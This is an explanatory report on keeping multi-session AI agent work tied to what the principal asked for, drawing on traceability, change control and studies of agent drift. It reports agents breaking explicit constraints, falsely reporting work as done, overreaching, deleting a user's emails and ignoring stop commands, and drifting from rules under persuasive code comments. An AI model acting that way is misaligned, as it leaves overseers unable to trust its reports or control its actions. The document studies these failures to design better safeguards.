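# Keeping long-running AI projects traceable to what the principal originally asked for

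## Long agent projects and the case for borrowing from software engineering

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools. It edits files, runs commands, reads the output and picks its next step, sometimes for hours or days on a project that usually belongs to someone else. The work can move away from what that person asked for without anyone deciding that it should. For example, the agent may lose track of a constraint, or misread the request in the first hour and base all its later work on the mistake. A project is traceable if someone can start from any piece of the result and find the part of the request it answers, or start from the request and find the corresponding work.

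Human software teams have long struggled to keep projects tied to the original request. For decades, engineers have used requirements traceability, change control and scope creep detection to deal with this problem, and developers are now adapting all three to agents. Most of the direct evidence on how well these adaptations work dates from 2026 and comes from software projects. Agents that review contracts or run market studies may well drift in the same ways, but there is little evidence on them.

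### How a project runs over many sessions

The principal is the person or organisation an agent works for, whose request defines the project. A language model on its own only produces text. Ordinary software between the model and the principal, which engineers call the harness, turns that text into action. It gives the model a set of tools, carries out the tool calls the model writes, returns the results, and supplies standing instructions and any notes from earlier work. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming.

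A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The request has to share that space with the standing instructions, every file the agent opens and the output of every command. One long error log can take up more room than the whole request. When the window is nearly full, the harness can replace earlier parts of the session with a summary, usually written by the model itself, in a process called compaction. Compaction does help agents. OpenAI attributes better scores for its model GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, to compaction together with a setting that retains the model's earlier reasoning. But after compaction, the agent has only as much of the request as the summary includes, unless the harness puts the original wording back in.

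A session is one continuous conversation between a user and an agent, and any sizeable project takes several. A new session normally begins with an empty context window. The agent gets the files as the last session left them and any notes the harness loads, but not the conversation in which the principal explained what the files were for.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered logs of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, or about a dozen sessions per repository (a repository stores a project's code and its history). The median session had five user messages in Claude Code and three in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. An earlier study by Baumann and colleagues, whose data the paper draws on, covered 6,000 sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls, or roughly 59 per session. So a developer typically writes a handful of messages,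 and the agent may take dozens of actions based on them.

A developer's messages to an agent seldom add up to a full statement of the task. Developers rarely specify everything at the start, as Tang and colleagues note; they refine the request turn by turn and often change direction once they see what the agent produces. By the third or fourth session, the request is scattered across chats, some of which have ended. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* that intent stated only in a chat disappears with the session, so teammates cannot review it and later agents cannot read it.

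### How much work people hand over

*Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports figures from the stock market listing prospectus of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. The prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a single line or a whole set of changes, or state how much of the code goes into use without human edits. We therefore can't infer much from the 90% figure about how long Claude works alone. The 45-fold growth matters more here, because an engineer who read every line in 2024 cannot read 45 times as many now and has to judge the work from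 something shorter than the full code.

Writing most of the code also falls far short of running the project. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports Anthropic's own estimate that Claude leads about a quarter of the work of building the company's next models.

The estimates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) come closer to measuring delegation, because they concern whole tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the results by how long a person would need. On tasks of two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, so about two in three still failed or needed somebody to step in. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign, so part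 of the rise could come from people learning which jobs to hand over. Success also varied widely by the kind of task. Agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, and on 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

### An invented example

Take an invented case. A company does its accounts with a program that its own developers maintain, and it asks an agent to add a monthly invoice export. The request comes with four conditions:

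- R1: The export is a CSV file, a plain-text table that any spreadsheet program can open.
- R2: Only finance staff can run it.
- R3: The database structure stays unchanged.
- R4: The work adds no new software packages, meaning ready-made code from outside.

Each of these is a requirement, a checkable statement of one thing the result must or must not do. Together they make up the specification, or spec, that the agent works from. Some are much easier to check than others. Anyone who opens the exported file can see whether it meets R1, and checking R2 takes two test accounts, one inside the finance department and one outside. R3 and R4 are harder to check because a program can break both and still produce a good export. Someone has to compare the database and the list of packages with their state before the work began.

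In the first session, the agent studies how the program stores invoices and writes the code that collects one month of them. It adds the access check in a later session and the tests in another. Suppose that partway through, the agent needs to record which invoices have already been sent, and the simplest way is to add a column to the invoice table. If R3 is missing from the summary, the agent sees no reason to avoid adding the column. The export works and the tests pass, and the company learns about the column months later, when it causes an error in another program.

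Similar things happen in real projects. Tang and colleagues describe a developer who wanted a minimal database change, to allow empty values in one column. The agent expanded it into a full migration workflow, the kind of process teams use to move a database from one structure to another.

### Three practices from human projects

Requirements traceability means recording links, called trace links, between each requirement and the code, tests, decisions and people that relate to it. On a large project, different people write the requirements, the code and the tests, sometimes years apart, and after a while nobody can say why a piece of code exists or what a change to one requirement will break. Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein, who gave the standard definition in 1994, emphasized being able to follow a requirement's life both forwards and backwards. In the invoice project, one trace link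 would run from R2 to the access check, and another from R2 to the test that tries to run the export from outside finance.

Customers also change their minds, and they often mention it to just one developer. Part of the team then builds the old version while the rest builds the new one, and nobody has assessed the effects of the change. Change control addresses this by having the team agree on a version of the requirements, called the baseline, that only an explicit decision can alter. Someone proposes a change, someone works out what it would affect, and a person with authority approves or refuses it and records the outcome. If finance decides it would rather have an Excel file, R1 changes through this process rather than through a passing remark in a chat.

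Scope creep is the growth of a project beyond its baseline without an explicit decision. Each addition is usually small and sensible, so human teams tend to notice late, when they run out of the time or money set aside for a smaller project. Detecting scope creep means comparing the work with the baseline and looking for orphan changes, which are changes that no requirement accounts for. If the agent also built a feature that e-mails the export to the company's outside accountants, that would be an orphan change, even if the accountants found it useful.

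The idea that a team should write the requirements first and hold the work to them is about five decades old, and so are the complaints about it. Agarwal and colleagues list the main ones: specs take a lot of work to write, they become outdated as the system changes, and they are hard to match with the code that satisfies them. They expect a different result this time because an agent can take in ordinary language. A spec no longer has to be formal, and a developer can draft one in minutes by talking with the agent that will carry it out. The researchers found spec files in more than 73,000 public repositories, almost all of them dating from 2025 or later, a sign of how fast developers have taken up spec-driven development. Until then, the evidence that it works had come largely from the people who make the tools.

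Agents also need written records more than human teams do. A developer who has spent three weeks on the invoice export remembers the meeting where someone ruled out changes to the database, but an agent in its fourth session has access to that rule only if it is in the files or notes that the harness loads.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for borrowing these practices depends on five premises. Most of the argument depends on the premise that somebody can write down the request, because without a written request there is nothing to link, update or compare. The other four premises could still be false even if that one is true.

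1. Someone can write the request down well enough to check the work against it. R4 is nearly there as it stands, since the list of packages either grew or it didn't. R1 leaves more open. "A CSV file" does not settle which columns the file contains, or whether an invoice that the company issued in January and the customer paid in February belongs in the January export.

2. People or agents can link the work to that record, and the links help. There are two claims in this. The links have to be accurate and cheap enough to make, and somebody has to do better work for having them, for instance by finding the access check faster when the company redefines who counts as finance staff.

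3. Someone can keep the record current when wishes change. Suppose the company decides halfway through that its auditors may run the export as well, and mentions this only in a chat. From then on R2 is out of date, and an agent that follows it to the letter builds the wrong thing.

4. Comparing the work with the record reveals the departures that matter. The comparison has to turn up the new database column, and it must not bury the column among dozens of harmless differences. Nor should the departures that matter most to the company be ones that nobody thought to write a requirement about.

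5. Someone other than the working agent checks and decides. An agent that had added the column could otherwise link it to R1 as a necessary step, report R3 as met, or simply reword R3. The checker may be a person or a separate agent, so long as the working agent cannot overrule the decision.

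## What the principal's original intent is

Suppose the agent finishes the invoice export and meets all four requirements. The file is a CSV, only finance staff can run the export, and the agent hasn't changed the database structure or the list of packages. Finance wanted the export so it could load the invoices into its tax program, but the program rejects the file because the dates are in the wrong format and there is no separate column for the tax rate. The first premise was that someone can write the request down well enough to check the work against it. Here the work passes that check, but finance still has to type its invoices into the tax program by hand.

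### Four senses of intent

When people talk about a principal's original intent, they can mean any of four things:

1. The words of the request. Finance asked for "a CSV file" and got one.
2. What the principal meant by the words. In much of Europe people write decimals with a comma, so spreadsheets there usually separate the columns of a CSV file with semicolons. If the company is German, the head of finance probably meant a file with semicolons, without ever having thought about it.
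3. The purpose behind the request. Finance wanted to get each month's invoices into the tax program without retyping them.
4. What the principal would now approve. Suppose that halfway through the project, the maker of the tax program brings out a version that reads invoices straight from the accounts database. Finance might happily drop the file altogether. But nobody has told finance, so finance has not decided anything.

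Each sense of intent needs its own check. Anyone can compare the work with the words of the request, if somebody kept them. Only the person who made the request can settle what they meant, and their memory of it may change once they see the result. The purpose is often the easiest to test. Here, one person could load a file into the tax program in a minute, but R1 to R4 don't include that test because nobody wrote the purpose down. Somebody has to ask finance which option it would approve now.

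Manning's *Introduction to Intent-Driven Development*, a preview of a programming book, shows the same gap in a security feature, a password reset for people whose accounts someone else has broken into. The agent builds a reset that changes the password, as requested, but does not end open sessions, so the intruder stays logged in. In the book's terms, the requirement is what the team should build, and the intent is why. The preview treats such cases as failures of communication rather than of the model.

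That diagnosis understates the models' own failures. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on requests that did include the purpose. Each task asked a coding agent to build or improve another agent, and the written request gave the goal (including what would count as serving the user), the interface, the constraints and the resources. When the task was to build an agent from scratch, the coding agent also got two worked examples to try its product on. The researchers then ran the finished product on six unseen cases, some of which covered things that the request stated but the examples left out.

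The strongest of the five models in the main comparison averaged 19.1 points out of 100 on these tasks. Products that had scored 90 or more on the examples by the end of development averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. Wang and colleagues found that the agents had often fitted their work to the examples and neglected the rest of the request. Building an agent is an unusually demanding job, so the scores are weak evidence of how a model would handle an invoice export. But the request did describe the missing behaviour, so it is not obvious that better communication by the principal would have helped.

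It is safer for an agent to use the purpose of a request to interpret unclear requirements and notice when to ask than to serve the purpose directly and treat the words as a hint. Purposes have no natural stopping point. Finance wants the file for its tax program, and it wants the tax program in order to file its taxes, so an agent that reasons far enough along this line could end up submitting a tax return. The agent may also have guessed the purpose wrongly, and the principal will find a wrong guess harder to spot than a departure from a written sentence. An agent that knew about the tax program could choose the right date format without asking permission, since R1 leaves the format open, but knowing about the program would not entitle it to drop the CSV file.

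### Intent that forms during the work

Some questions about the original intent have no answer. The head of finance may never have considered whether the export should include cancelled invoices, and if the agent asks, she will decide then. Many developers also work out what they want only as they go, as Tang and colleagues noted, and some draft a specification partly to find out. Recording the first message as the complete intent therefore overstates what the principal had in mind.

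The principal's later additions can be clarifications, revisions or discoveries. A clarification states the original wish more clearly, as when finance explains that "monthly" means the invoices issued in a calendar month, regardless of when the customer pays. A revision replaces that wish with a new one, as when finance decides it would rather have an Excel file.

A discovery is a conflict that nobody foresaw. Suppose the tax program needs each customer's tax number and the database has no place to store one. Finance cannot have both a file that loads automatically and an unchanged database structure unless the numbers are stored somewhere else. The agent cannot determine from the original request which of these the company prefers.

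All three belong in the record, but in different forms. A clarification can replace the working text of a requirement as long as the old words stay on file. For a revision, the record should include both versions, the date, and the name of the person who decided, because anyone who later judges work done before that date has to know that it followed the old version. For a discovery, someone should write down the conflict as well as the choice. Otherwise a developer who finds a tax-number column in the database next year will take it for a plain breach of R3 and may try to fix it.

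Distinguishing clarifications from revisions needs the most care, because a clarification requires nobody's approval. The agent in the earlier example added a column to record which invoices the company had sent. If it then noted in the spec that R3 was only ever about existing columns, it would be making a revision, though the note would look like a clarification. A rough test is whether the principal, on the day of the request, would have recognised the new sentence as what they meant. The test doesn't work for cancelled invoices, because the principal had no earlier meaning to recognise. In that case it is safer to record the answer as a new decision, with the name of whoever made it.

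An agent can therefore fail by keeping to the first wording. If finance has properly switched to Excel and the agent still produces a CSV file, it is following a request that no longer stands. If the agent finds out about the missing tax numbers and delivers a useless file anyway because doing so doesn't technically violate R1 or R3, it has followed the wording without telling finance the one fact it needed. The first wording is still worth preserving exactly, because it is the only one of the four senses that nobody can reinterpret later, and without it nobody can tell whether a later version clarifies the request or changes it.

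### Tracing a requirement back to its source

Gotel and Finkelstein define traceability as following a requirement both forwards and backwards, and they divide it at the point where the requirement enters the specification. Pre-requirements-specification traceability covers the people who wanted the requirement, their reasons, and the discussions that turned several wishes into one sentence. Post-requirements-specification traceability links the requirement to the design, code and tests that carry it out. Their 1994 paper, *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*, drew on studies of more than 100 practitioners and concluded that most of the problems people blamed on poor traceability came from weak pre-requirements-specification traceability.

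In the invoice project, a forward link from R3 leads to a comparison of the database before and after the work. A backward link might lead to a developer who maintains a second program that reads the same invoice table and crashes if the table has an unexpected column. If that reason is recorded, the agent can see that a separate new table might be harmless and knows whom to ask, which it couldn't tell from a prohibition whose scope is unclear.

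The backward link also shows who can change the requirement. The company is the principal, but different people in it set different requirements. Finance wanted the CSV file, a developer asked for R3, and R4, the ban on new packages, perhaps came from whoever looks after security. If the head of finance tells the agent that an extra column is fine, she is changing a requirement that she has no authority to change.

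Tracing backwards is harder than tracing forwards because one end of the link is usually a person or a conversation. Forward links connect items in the same repository, and software can propose them by comparing texts, but an unrecorded conversation has no text to compare. People also leave, and those who stay tend to remember a decision longer than the reason for it.

Agents make it easier in one way and harder in another to trace requirements to the principal's intent. A request typed to an agent is already text, so a harness could save the conversation and link each requirement to the message it came from, which human teams could rarely do with their meetings. But developers now often draft specs with the agent, as Agarwal and colleagues describe, and some sentences in such a spec will be the agent's own. A developer who skims the draft and accepts it may never notice that R5, say, began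 as a guess. The record then makes the guess look like the principal's request, and forward links from R5 would be accurate but would connect the code to something nobody asked for.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The companies that train the models have to take a position on this, and two of them publish theirs. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The version released on 29 October 2026 is built around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives as the reason that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address.

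Under the new version, a model should not just read an instruction literally but work out who is trying to achieve what. OpenAI is just as wary of a model that infers too much. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may consider how a user would react to overlooked consequences, and raise them, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually choose "as a decision the user has already made". OpenAI therefore lets a model use the fourth sense of intent, what the principal would now approve, as a reason to raise an issue but never as permission to act.

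日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news article that compares the October text with the August one, describes a new section on memory and other context. Under this section, the model should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations so that users need not repeat themselves, and should keep what the user said separate from what the model inferred. In a project record, this separation would distinguish a requirement finance stated from one the agent made up while drafting.

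Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules on autonomous work, models already had to stay within a scope agreed with the user, covering which sub-goals they may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when they must stop and ask. According to 日本時事新聞, the 2026 version requires explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user well beyond what the request naturally implies, or harm others beyond social norms. The model should also tell the user about trade-offs between cost, speed and quality where they matter. Mowshowitz notes a related addition that bars a model from getting round a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or taking it indirectly.

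OpenAI has also moved the principle on side effects from a level that no instruction can override to one that a user can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he reports an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it changes little in practice, given what users could already allow. In long projects, the move makes it worth recording which side effects the principal has agreed to and in what words, since a vague instruction such as "do whatever it takes" is a poor basis for changing a database.

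In the January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want, rather than giving it an ordered set of overridable rules. Claude should read the immediate request "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want new content. Claude should also weigh the final goal behind the request and the unstated standards the work should meet, such as staying in the project's existing programming language.

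One of Anthropic's examples closely fits the invoice project. A user who asks Claude to fix a bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. Claude considers the user's broader goal when deciding what to report, but keeps its changes roughly within what the user asked for.

Although their documents differ in style, OpenAI and Anthropic both want the model to infer the goal behind literal instructions and then leave decisions to the person. They differ more in what they emphasise about asking the person questions. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and thinks the October revision widened that difference.

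OpenAI expects a model to ask the user when it risks misreading a request. The 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a model that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. It tells the model to work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. The 2026 version extends this to requests the user might not stand by on reflection. In one example, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is an intended exception or whether the user would rather wait a little. OpenAI counts both simply placing the order and flatly refusing as violations.

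Like the rule about sweets, R3 was set in advance to guard against a temptation that was likely to arise during the work. When a developer in the third session types "just add a column", that instruction conflicts with R3. Under the 2025 version, a later instruction normally supersedes an earlier one of equal authority, but the lava cake example points to a better response, which is to ask whether the developer means to make an exception to R3. The question takes one sentence, and the project can record the answer as a decision rather than leave two conflicting instructions in the record.

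Anthropic gives more weight to the delay that asking causes. It wants Claude to request clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but an agent that stops and waits during a long autonomous task can lose hours. Claude should therefore look for a way to ask a human while continuing with other work, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. If Claude sees no way to do a task as specified, it may simply report that. In the case of the missing tax numbers, reporting the conflict would be the right response.

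Both documents describe behaviour the companies are training for. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). Mowshowitz complains more specifically that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The lava cake example is easier than most cases in a long project because the user is present, the old rule is known, and nothing else depends on the answer.

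### Whether agents ask

*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a "fast" database query. A colleague will probably ask how fast, and under what workload, but an agent may pick its own meaning of "fast" and return code that appears to answer the request. One of the 15 practitioners interviewed for the paper described the agent as "making a decision even if I don't". The paper also reports the practice of writing "must" instead of "should", because the agent may treat "should" as optional. It adds that once the code exists, it is difficult to tell the developer's assumptions from the agent's.

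In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether coding agents do better when they can ask the user questions. They took real problem reports on public software projects from SWE-bench Verified and had a language model rewrite them without important details. Agents worked from the full report, from the shortened report alone, or from the shortened report with the chance to question a second model, which played the user and knew the missing details. On the shortened reports, asking questions improved the agents' success rate by up to 74% compared with not asking. However, the models had trouble telling complete reports from incomplete ones, and they seldom asked questions unless their instructions encouraged it.

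Those models date from 2024 and 2025. The simulated user was always available and always knew the answer, which makes asking look more useful than it is. More recent agents do ask for clarification in everyday use. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks in Claude Code, Claude stopped for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. The most common reason, at about 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Vague or incomplete requests accounted for about 13%.

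Such counts do not measure how often Claude should have asked but did not. An agent can ask about a choice only if it notices it, and the agent in the invoice project has no reason to suspect that a tax program exists. It will treat the date format as a routine detail and pick one. Encouraging it to ask more would not fix this, and asking about every such detail would soon wear out whoever had to answer. A list of assumptions might catch the error with less effort. If the agent notes "dates written year first; nobody specified this" beside R1, someone in finance who knows the tax program can correct it in seconds, before the rest of the export depends on it.

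## How agents depart from the request over a long project

The largest body of evidence on how agents depart from requests in everyday work comes from Tang and colleagues, who searched their 20,574 coding sessions for cases where a developer objected to what the agent had done. A language model read each session in full, because an objection may make sense only alongside an earlier instruction, and had to quote the messages supporting each finding. A second pass rejected almost half of the findings, such as those about behaviour the developer had never complained about, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two people checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

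An episode can involve several kinds of failure, so the shares below add up to more than 100%. The examples are invented.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example from the invoice project |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Adds a database column despite R3 |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Exports the invoices customers paid that month, not those the company issued |
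| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | Reports the access check as working without having tried it |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Lists some invoices twice |
| Misdiagnosed the technical situation | 11.56% | Blames the network when the database address is wrong |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Builds a feature that e-mails the export to the accountants |
| Ran malformed or misdirected commands | 2.87% | Runs the tests on an old copy of the program |

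These figures are shares of the episodes, not of all sessions. Broken constraints made up 49.49% of episodes in command-line tools such as Claude Code, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks, and 32.26% in code editors. In 27.56% of the episodes with a false report, the agent had also broken a constraint, and had typically reported the developer's condition as met. An agent that added the column and then marked R3 as met would belong in this group.

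Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became rarer relative to the number of messages developers sent. Broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of these episodes, while the share involving faulty code, misdiagnosis and overreach shrank. Because episodes became rarer overall, this does not necessarily mean that agents break constraints more often than before. The evidence of a rise is weaker for false reports, where the increase is not statistically significant in editors or command-line tools taken separately. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may favour passing tests, which is easier to measure than following a developer's rules or reporting honestly.

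The method only includes episodes where a developer objected, so it misses problems that developers overlooked or quietly fixed, such as the forbidden column that the company discovers months later. It probably also makes agents look more dependent on correction than they are. Agents corrected themselves in only 2.99% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, but mistakes that agents repaired before anyone complained would rarely have entered the sample. All the sessions come from developers who published their logs, which leaves out most work inside companies.

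The causes of these departures are harder to establish than their forms. The labelling model attributed 36.49% of episodes to a failure to follow an instruction the agent had clearly received, 15.36% to an ambiguous or incomplete instruction, and only 4.30% to lost context. It could not determine a cause in 26.85%. In a checked sample, its cause labels matched those of human experts 72% of the time. Lost context may well be undercounted, because the log can look much the same whether the agent ignored a developer's rule or no longer had it in context.

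Most everyday sessions are also too short to lose much context. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of the load that coding agents place on model servers, found at least one compaction in 9.7% of sessions, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions. The 4.30% figure is therefore a poor guide to projects that run for days.

### Five mechanisms

In the invoice project, at least five different mechanisms could lead an agent to add the forbidden column:

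1. Missing information. The company ruled out database changes in a chat that has since ended, and nobody copied R3 into a file that the new session loads.
2. Compaction. R3 was in the session, but the summary left it out.
3. Imitation. The earlier part of the session contains several database changes, and the agent continues the pattern.
4. Competing values. A comment in the code warns that customers may be billed twice unless the table records which invoices have gone out, and the agent gives this more weight than R3.
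5. Plain error. The agent has R3 in its context window and still runs a command that alters the table as a side effect.

A better record helps most directly with missing information and compaction, because it can supply the sentence the agent lacks. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that agents do much better once they can obtain missing details. Compaction is more troublesome in one respect, because the principal stated the rule and has no reason to think the agent has lost it.

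### What compaction removes

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on long tasks and varied how early the harness compacted the session. Scores hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But on one benchmark, which asks agents to reproduce research papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 when the harness compacted early and about 0.60 when it compacted later.

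The summaries lost a lot of information that the scores did not reflect. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild an existing program and was not allowed to copy it, use the internet, or wrap the original in new code. These three rules appeared only in the first message. On average, the summary was missing about one of them after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

The researchers also looked at instructions from real users. Compaction preserved about 81% of them overall, but it dropped 6.2% of the statements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues attribute the level scores to the files on disk. An agent that has forgotten what it was building can reread its own code, but a prohibition usually exists only in the conversation. In the invoice project, the agent could infer R1 from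 the half-written export but could not infer R3 from anything in the code.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether models break a rule that has gone missing from their context. Each test began with a rule, such as a ban on sending e-mail outside the company, continued with routine work, and ended with a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke the rule when they could see the whole conversation. After compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs. In a further test on one model, GLM-5.1, a summary without the rule led to violations in 60% of runs, and the same summary with the rule restored led to none. This is good evidence that the missing rule, rather than the length of the session, caused the violations.

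The 30% depends on how much the harness compresses the context and on the kind of rule. The models broke the rules in 7% of runs when summaries could be up to 300 words long, and in 28% when the limit was 15 words. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, which models tend to respect without being told. R3 is specific to one organisation, and no model would infer it without being told.

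In Chen's experiment, violations returned to zero when the harness reinserted the exact wording of the rule after every compaction. This added only about 47 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Somebody still has to choose which sentences to reinsert, which is easy with four numbered requirements and much harder when the rules are scattered through a chat.

A reported incident from February 2026 fits the same pattern, although it involved e-mail rather than software. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which messages in her inbox to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to her explanation, quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog, the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction. The agent lost the instruction during compaction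 and then began deleting messages.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes this diagnosis to Yue herself. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she also said that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. The lost instruction does not explain why the agent carried on after she had repeatedly told it to stop.

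### Imitation of earlier work

An agent can also move away from a goal that is still in its context window. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured this goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any other message, told the agent either to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in or to maximise profit, depending on the run. The agent then received news reports and e-mails from stakeholders arguing for the opposite goal, but none ordered it to change.

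The researchers compared each run under pressure with an undisturbed baseline run. Let *b* be the share of the available money that the agent put into stocks matching its goal in the baseline run, and *e* the share in the run under pressure. The drift score is then:

drift = *b* − *e* if *e* is smaller than *b*, and 0 otherwise

If the agent put 80% of its money into matching stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2 out of a maximum of 1. A second score measures inaction, the failure to sell stocks that no longer suit the goal.

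When the system prompt only stated a profit goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 under pressure. Adding a few sentences that told the agent this was its only goal and that it should ignore emissions removed most of the drift. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means of cutting emissions later, then return to its original goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps.

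To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one meaningless message of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agent continues whatever it appears to have been doing. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies gibberish also gets a high drift score, even though it hasn't adopted another goal.

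All four models are now out of date, and Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare later models because it was already too easy for the best of the four. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this. The newer models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed practically no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal, and in the hardest version only GPT-5.1 did.

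Many of the models that failed to recover had identified the right goal and invested new money correctly, but did not sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. Restating the goal would not have helped them much. Telling GPT-5 mini explicitly that the goal covered existing holdings as well as new money did help. By analogy, an agent that joins the invoice project late may do better with the instruction "compare the database with its structure before the project and report every difference" than with "the database structure stays unchanged". The analogy is limited because Menon and colleagues gave the second model the whole earlier conversation, whereas a new coding session usually inherits only files and notes.

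A model's own earlier work can also keep it on an outdated goal. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing the old goal. Updating a spec file mid-session may therefore not be enough unless someone also tells the agent what has changed.

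An agent whose manner of speaking changes during a long session may still be working on exactly what the principal asked for, so not every change is goal drift. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 long sessions from real projects and found that many models' manner of speaking had already shifted at the earliest point measured. For example, a model that normally denies having preferences would name a favourite programming language. Compaction did not reliably reverse the shift.

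### Competing values

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a project contains arguments against a rule. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each worked through 12 requests in a small codebase. The system prompt included a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, and in some runs the code contained comments urging the agent to break it.

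The effect was stronger in one direction than the other. One rule told the agent to save time by relying on a stored login check instead of checking again before each sensitive operation. When the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini went from following this rule to breaking it in every run by the ninth request. When the researchers reversed the rule and the comments, it showed no such drift. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely drifted on that rule, but under pressure it broke other rules that went against privacy and security. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, released personal data when the comments argued that this was useful. The direction of drift therefore depends on the model, and an agent may break a rule that protects privacy even though most models favour privacy.

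Each experiment had only ten runs, and the rules were somewhat contrived to force a clear choice. Some of the comments also claimed authority. One was a mandatory compliance notice that immediately banned the release of identifiable user data and cited a legal department warning about major fines. An agent that obeys such a notice may be acting on its own values, or it may think the notice is a newer instruction from the company.

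A record that only repeats the rule cannot help much here, because the rule was in the system prompt throughout. A backward link to the reason for the rule and the person who can change it would be more useful. If a comment in the invoice program warns that an old package has a security hole and recommends a new one, the link lets the agent take the conflict with R4 to the person responsible for that rule. The agent should not install the new package on its own authority, even if the comment turns out to be right.

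### Errors that build up over successive requests

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 coding agents on 26 software tasks, each spread over 5 to 15 rounds. A new round could extend, correct or contradict earlier requirements. Agents built on their own code from earlier rounds, and the tests covered every requirement still in force. Each agent had four attempts at a task, and a round counted as passed if at least one attempt reached it and passed. The pass rate fell from 46.7% in round 1 to 21.3% in round 5 and 7.7% in round 10.

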